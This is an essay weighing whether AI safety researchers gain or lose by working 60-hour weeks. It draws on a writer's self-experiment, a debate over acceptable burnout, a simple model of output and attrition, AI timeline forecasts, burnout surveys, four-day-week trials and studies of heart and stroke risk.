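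He also reports that as the pace burns him out, he gets worse at writing and at spotting technical dead ends. A researcher who can't recognise a dead end may spend many of their extra hours in one. Lambert, who rowed for Cornell as a student, thinks AI researchers could learn from athletes to value rest, because mental sharpness can decline faster than physical performance. He doesn't say how many hours he works or compare his output in long and short weeks.

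### Bye's experiment on herself

Bye did make such a comparison, though over days. She wrote for one hour a day on two days, then four hours a day on two days, then eight hours a day on two days. Each "hour" was a 50-minute session. She counted words, giving proofread words a tenth of the weight of drafted ones and adding bonuses for useful thinking that produced few words. The table sets her output on a one-hour day at 1:

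| Hours a day | Total output | Average output per hour | Output added by each extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.3 |

The eight-hour days produced about 60% more than the four-hour days, so Bye could still write productively after four hours. Each of the last four hours added about a third as much as the hour on a one-hour day, but not much less than each of hours two to four. She concluded that she could do more than four hours of deep work, but would probably do better to write consistently for a few hours each day.

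The figures depend heavily on the two one-hour days, and one of those hours was her most productive of all 26. In a later five-day trial, writing one to three hours a day, she averaged 727 words an hour, close to the 750 she wrote on the more ordinary of the two one-hour days. Her speed therefore may not drop much within the first three hours.

The order of the days is a bigger problem. The eight-hour days came last, and midway through the second of them Bye was tired of writing and her repetitive strain injury was flaring up, so the earlier days may have caused some of the fall in output. She also knew how long she was working and expected a large effect. The count was a poor measure of quality, so a page of clumsy argument could score as well as a good one.

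Six days is too short to show what happens over months. One reader remembers a book on writing faster whose author ran a longer series of trials. She first increased her words per hour, but wrote for less time each day. Next she increased her words per day, but wrote less on the following days. Finally she tried to write as much as possible in a month, burned out, and couldn't write for several months.

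A reader could run a better trial by working 40 tracked hours a week for some fortnights and 50 for others, in random order, on a similar mix of tasks. Fortnights are better than single weeks because a slump after the first long week then counts against the longer schedule. The reader would need to choose a measure of output in advance, and could ask a colleague to rate the work without telling them which schedule produced it.

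Even then, only large differences would be detectable. Suppose a person's weekly output varies by about 30% for reasons unrelated to hours. With *n* weeks on each schedule, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/*n*), treating the weeks as independent. Six weeks on each schedule give a standard error of about 17%, so a difference would have to be roughly 35% to distinguish it from chance. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 72 weeks on each schedule, or nearly three years in total. Twelve weeks would still be long enough for someone to notice that 50-hour weeks badly disrupt their sleep.

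## Burnout and the number of years the work must last

A trial that lasts a few months can't show whether someone who works 60 hours a week will still be in the field after five years. How much staying that long matters depends on how many years the work is expected to remain useful. If everything useful has to happen in the next 18 months, burning out in the third year doesn't reduce a researcher's useful work.

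### How much burnout is acceptable

Anna Salamon, who had been involved in AI safety for over a decade, argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that people in the field burn out more often than is good for the field. Buck Shlegeris, the Buck in Siebe's thread, replied in 2022 by asking what rate of burnout would be optimal, and tentatively suggested that it might be fairly high. He thought some people are good enough to get a job in alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Trying 60 hours might be the best bet for them, even though they could burn out and give up alignment work for good. He thought the case was stronger if labour now is worth much more than labour later, for example because many more people will want to join the field.

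Salamon agreed that people working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than people working 35 if a single engineering project were all that could affect AI safety and a person's part in it would last a year or two. She didn't think the field was in that situation. She did not expect transformative AI within two years, and thought a newcomer could hope to be more productive by then, which would roughly offset the arrival of other people. Organisations would also want veterans who knew how they worked. In 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five or ten years, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible.

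She also questioned how much a borderline hire adds. Such a hire contributes only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, and takes up the time of managers, who were already in short supply. Someone who isn't hired can still do useful work elsewhere.

Her main objection was that the field was confused about what would help, so it needed people who would notice when a project had stopped making sense and backtrack even if they lost face. Short sprints aside, she expected people who average 35 hours a week to do this more than people who average 60. She had no data on this, and someone who spends longer on a problem also has more chances to see what is wrong with it. But a team that spends a year on the wrong experiment gains very little by working 60 hours a week instead of 40.

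Shlegeris said he agreed with "a bunch of this" but didn't say which parts. Another commenter thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether it leads to burnout. They suggested trying many jobs on different teams to find one that a person can do for 60 hours a week, and noticing which features of each job are energising. This would keep much of the benefit Shlegeris wanted at a lower risk. But it is harder for the people he had in mind, since someone who is only just good enough to be hired may not have several teams to choose from.

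### A model of hours and leaving

Salamon and Shlegeris disagreed partly about quantities, and a simple model can show which ones matter most. Suppose a person produces the same amount each year until they leave the field for good, and that their yearly chance of leaving is *p*. Over *T* years:

expected output = yearly output × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*) / *p*

The fraction is the expected number of years they work, because they work the first year for certain, the second with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on.

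The numbers below are invented. Someone working 40 hours a week produces 1 unit of work a year and has a 5% chance of leaving each year. At 60 hours, the chance of leaving is 20%, and they produce either 1.2 units a year at 80% efficiency, as in the earlier example, or 1.5 units with no loss of efficiency.

| Years | 40 hours, output 1 | 60 hours, output 1.2 | 60 hours, output 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
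| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.93 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.54 | 4.43 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 4.03 | 5.04 |
| 6 | 5.30 | 4.43 | 5.53 |
| 7 | 6.03 | 4.74 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 5.36 | 6.69 |

If a 60-hour week produces 1.2 units a year, it yields more total output than the shorter week over two years but less over five, and the totals are equal at between three and four years. At 1.5 units a year, they are equal at between six and seven years. The simplified munitions curve implies about 1.4 units, which would put that point between five and six years.

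Nobody has measured *p* for AI safety or EA at any number of hours, and the result is sensitive to it. With an output of 1.2, the 60-hour week produces more in total over five years if the yearly chance of leaving is below about 14%, and over ten years if it is below about 9%.

Shlegeris's point about the value of labour now can also change the result, but only if that value falls quickly. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, the crossover moves only to about four years. If it is worth half the previous year's, the 60-hour week produces more value over any number of years.

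His borderline candidate produces nothing in that job at 35 hours a week, so the 60-hour week produces more whatever *p* is. But if the same person could produce 0.8 units a year somewhere else, with a 5% chance of leaving, the 60-hour job would stay ahead for only about six years.

The model's biggest omission is that many people who burn out recover and return to work. The 5% and 20% could instead be yearly chances of a burnout from which the person recovers. The 60-hour week, at 1.2 units a year, would then produce more on average unless each burnout took away more than about a year of work. The case for shorter weeks is therefore much weaker if burnout usually means a few bad months than if it usually ends a career.

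Other omissions favour the shorter week. People get better at their jobs, so someone who leaves early may miss their best years. Burnout also affects colleagues, who have to take over unfinished work. A commenter on *Advice to a new EA org employee* worried that poor mental health would harm the decisions of people with a lot of responsibility, even if very powerful AI is only five years away.

### Shorter timelines in 2026

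When Salamon wrote her post, she said she would not be too surprised if the period of highest risk came in a couple of years, or in more than thirty. Some forecasters now expect it very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI will advance. All of its forecasters think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

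This strengthens Shlegeris's argument, because the longer week is ahead after two years in the table. It also undermines the part of Salamon's reply that relied on having more than two years. But people have to choose their hours without knowing which forecast is right.

Suppose someone decides to work 60 hours a week for two years and then drop to 40 if the work still matters. If 60 hours a week produces 1.2 units a year, they can expect to produce 0.21 units more over the two years than they would at 40 hours. But they have a 36% chance of having left by the start of the third year. If the work turns out to matter for ten years, their expected total is 6.47 units, compared with 8.03 at 40 hours throughout, a loss of 1.56. They would need to be about 88% sure that the work will matter for only two years, rather than ten, for the 60-hour plan to be worth it. If 60 hours produces 1.5 units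 a year, 58% is enough. Both thresholds would be lower if work is worth more before very powerful AI arrives than afterwards.

The forecasts also don't give a date when human work on safety will stop mattering. A company could automate its AI research while people still had useful work to do in government or in checking the automated researchers' output. Lifland and colleagues want an industry pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, the work would have to last more years, and the field would need people who hadn't already burned out.

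Salamon said her view depended less on timelines than on how poorly people understood what would make AI safe. In 2022 she thought many people who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general abilities. With only one year left, people would have less time to use new skills, but a short deadline doesn't make it clearer which project will help. Someone who has to finish a safety test before a model's release has a better reason to work 60 hours a week than someone who is still choosing between research directions.

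### How common burnout is

Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare, building the EA community and other causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 56% felt guilt. About half (52%) said psychological challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few showed signs of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

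The respondents chose to take part, and people who had struggled may have been more interested in answering, but anyone who had burned out and left for good was less likely to see the survey. Burnout could also mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The 59% therefore can't be used as *p*, the yearly chance of leaving permanently. Considering leaving is also much more common than leaving.

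A writer on the EA Forum used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to estimate how much productivity AI safety loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7% of total output (80% range about 3% to 13%), which is equivalent to about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The writer, who had only skimmed the model's working, guessed that the true loss was larger. The estimate doesn't show how much of the loss comes from long hours or how much could be prevented.

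One reader replied that the problem might not be specific to work on existential risk, and used an AI model to find similar figures for early-career academics. In one survey, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In another, 42% often felt like impostors, compared with 60% in Greenberg's survey. The surveys asked different questions, so the gaps between them mean little. Another reader objected that academics also have bad pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The first reader answered that many people in AI safety must keep applying for fellowships that last only a few months. If job insecurity causes much of the strain, longer contracts might help more than working fewer hours.

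Someone else pointed out that strain and motivation can have the same cause. Believing the stakes are very high may lead people to change careers and work hard, but also make them anxious. Making them care less would probably reduce both strain and motivation, so the 6–7% can't simply be counted as recoverable output.

### Causes other than long hours

The model assumes that working 60 hours instead of 40 raises the chance of leaving from 5% to 20%. If burnout has little to do with hours, the gap could be much smaller. If the chance of leaving were the same for both schedules, the 60-hour week would produce more in total over any number of years, as long as it produced more each year.

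Long hours contribute to burnout but are not always the cause, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we get burned out*. The careers adviser who wrote it burned out during a literature PhD that seemed disconnected from the problems they cared about. They note that some people work ten-hour days without burning out, while someone who stares at a blank thesis page for three hours a day may burn out quickly. Other possible causes include unrealistic expectations, an unsupportive workplace and work that a person believes in but dislikes. A holiday may bring only temporary relief if these problems remain.

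An account of a 2026 residency in the San Francisco Bay Area describes a similar case in AI safety. One resident was fairly sure about making a major life change to work in the field, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career. The writer thought workload alone didn't explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from personal life, and colleagues, housemates and people at evening events all talked about AI. A senior programme manager suggested that people can burn out without working the longest hours because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. Both explanations are impressions, and the writer didn't compare people who worked different hours.

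A commenter on Salamon's post attributed the burnout they had seen to poor working conditions, such as high pressure with little power or management, or to promises of support that turned out to be false. Salamon replied that she had heard people justify leaving bad conditions in place by saying that AI risk is an emergency. A manager who leaves them in place may lose more work to burnout than they save by not fixing them.

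Long hours could still make many of these causes worse. Someone with a confusing job and no friends outside work has less time to deal with either problem if they work 60 hours a week.

### Shorter weeks and burnout

The largest trial of a four-day week gives some evidence that cutting hours reduces burnout. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, the sociologists Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and their colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries for six months. Staff kept their full pay. The Jerusalem Post reports that burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, a drop of about 11% of the scale's length, and that job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale from 0 to 10.

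*Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) describes a trial in which employees cut their week by an average of about five hours. Those who cut more hours generally saw larger improvements in well-being and health, and the gains were still there after a year. Employees at 12 companies that had been interested in the trial but didn't go ahead showed no similar improvement.

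The researchers did not assign companies to the two groups at random, and the companies that took part may have had more reason to think a shorter week would suit them. Employees rated their own well-being and may have exaggerated the benefits to keep their day off. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that companies had about eight weeks beforehand to cut unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, which could have produced some of the improvement. The study didn't analyse company-wide productivity, so researchers can't use it to estimate how much output they would lose by working five hours less a week.

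Smaller studies mostly found similar results. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review of shorter weeks at full pay, reports that mental health improved in nine of the 11 studies that measured it, and that no study found a significant negative result. None of this research tested a cut from 60 hours to 50, which might help more than the same cut from an ordinary week.

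### Long hours and physical health

Working 55 hours or more a week may also damage the heart and brain. In *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, produced for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) used pooled studies to estimate the risks. People who worked at least 55 hours a week had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, than people who worked 35–40 hours. On this basis, they attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to long hours. They found no clear increase in either risk at 41–48 hours. At 49–54 hours, they estimated a 13% higher risk of stroke, but the evidence was limited.

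These hours are closer to clock hours than to tracked hours, so a researcher who tracks 45 hours a week may already be above the 55-hour threshold.

Researchers disagree about how much of the link is causal. *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (Rugulies, 2024) describes a dispute over whether the studies of heart disease adequately allowed for differences in health habits. The heart risk may also apply only to workers of low socioeconomic position. A Danish study found no clear increase among all people working over 48 hours a week, but a 27% increase among those of low socioeconomic position. Another Danish study found no increase in strokes overall, but did find more strokes caused by bleeding. Most AI safety researchers are well educated and do desk work, so the average figures may overstate their risk.

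The size of the risk also depends on age. If a young researcher's chance of a stroke over some period is 0.5%, a 35% increase raises it to about 0.7%. Pega and colleagues assumed a delay of about ten years between long hours and disease, so these risks matter little for a two-year plan, but they matter more to someone who expects to work 60 hours a week until retirement.

### Keeping a sustainable pace

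In the interview summarised by Rodriguez (2026), Greenberg argues that working very hard out of fear and then needing a long rest is a bad strategy, even for purely altruistic goals. He thinks people can test other sources of motivation, such as working with someone else or rewarding themselves, on small tasks before giving up guilt as a motivator. A planned sprint is different because the person decides in advance when to stop.

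80,000 Hours' advice on burnout focuses more on working conditions than on hours. It says one of the most consistent findings in burnout research is that support from colleagues, managers and mental health professionals helps. It also recommends asking a manager what doing the job well means, since people without clear goals can easily feel they are failing. Both could lower the risk of burnout without reducing working hours, so they are worth trying even for someone who plans to keep working 60 hours a week.

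Bye's 2025 post *You're enough* rejects the idea that people must work as much as they can bear. She admires people who work long hours, as she admires those who give away half their income, but doesn't expect either. She respects people who do the most impactful work they can, whether they manage 70 hours a week or, because of illness, only 15. In a reply to a comment, she said it is also fine to trade some impact for happiness. Bye averages less than 40 hours a week because of chronic health problems, and finds she is happier and gets more done when she doesn't blame herself for needing more rest than others.
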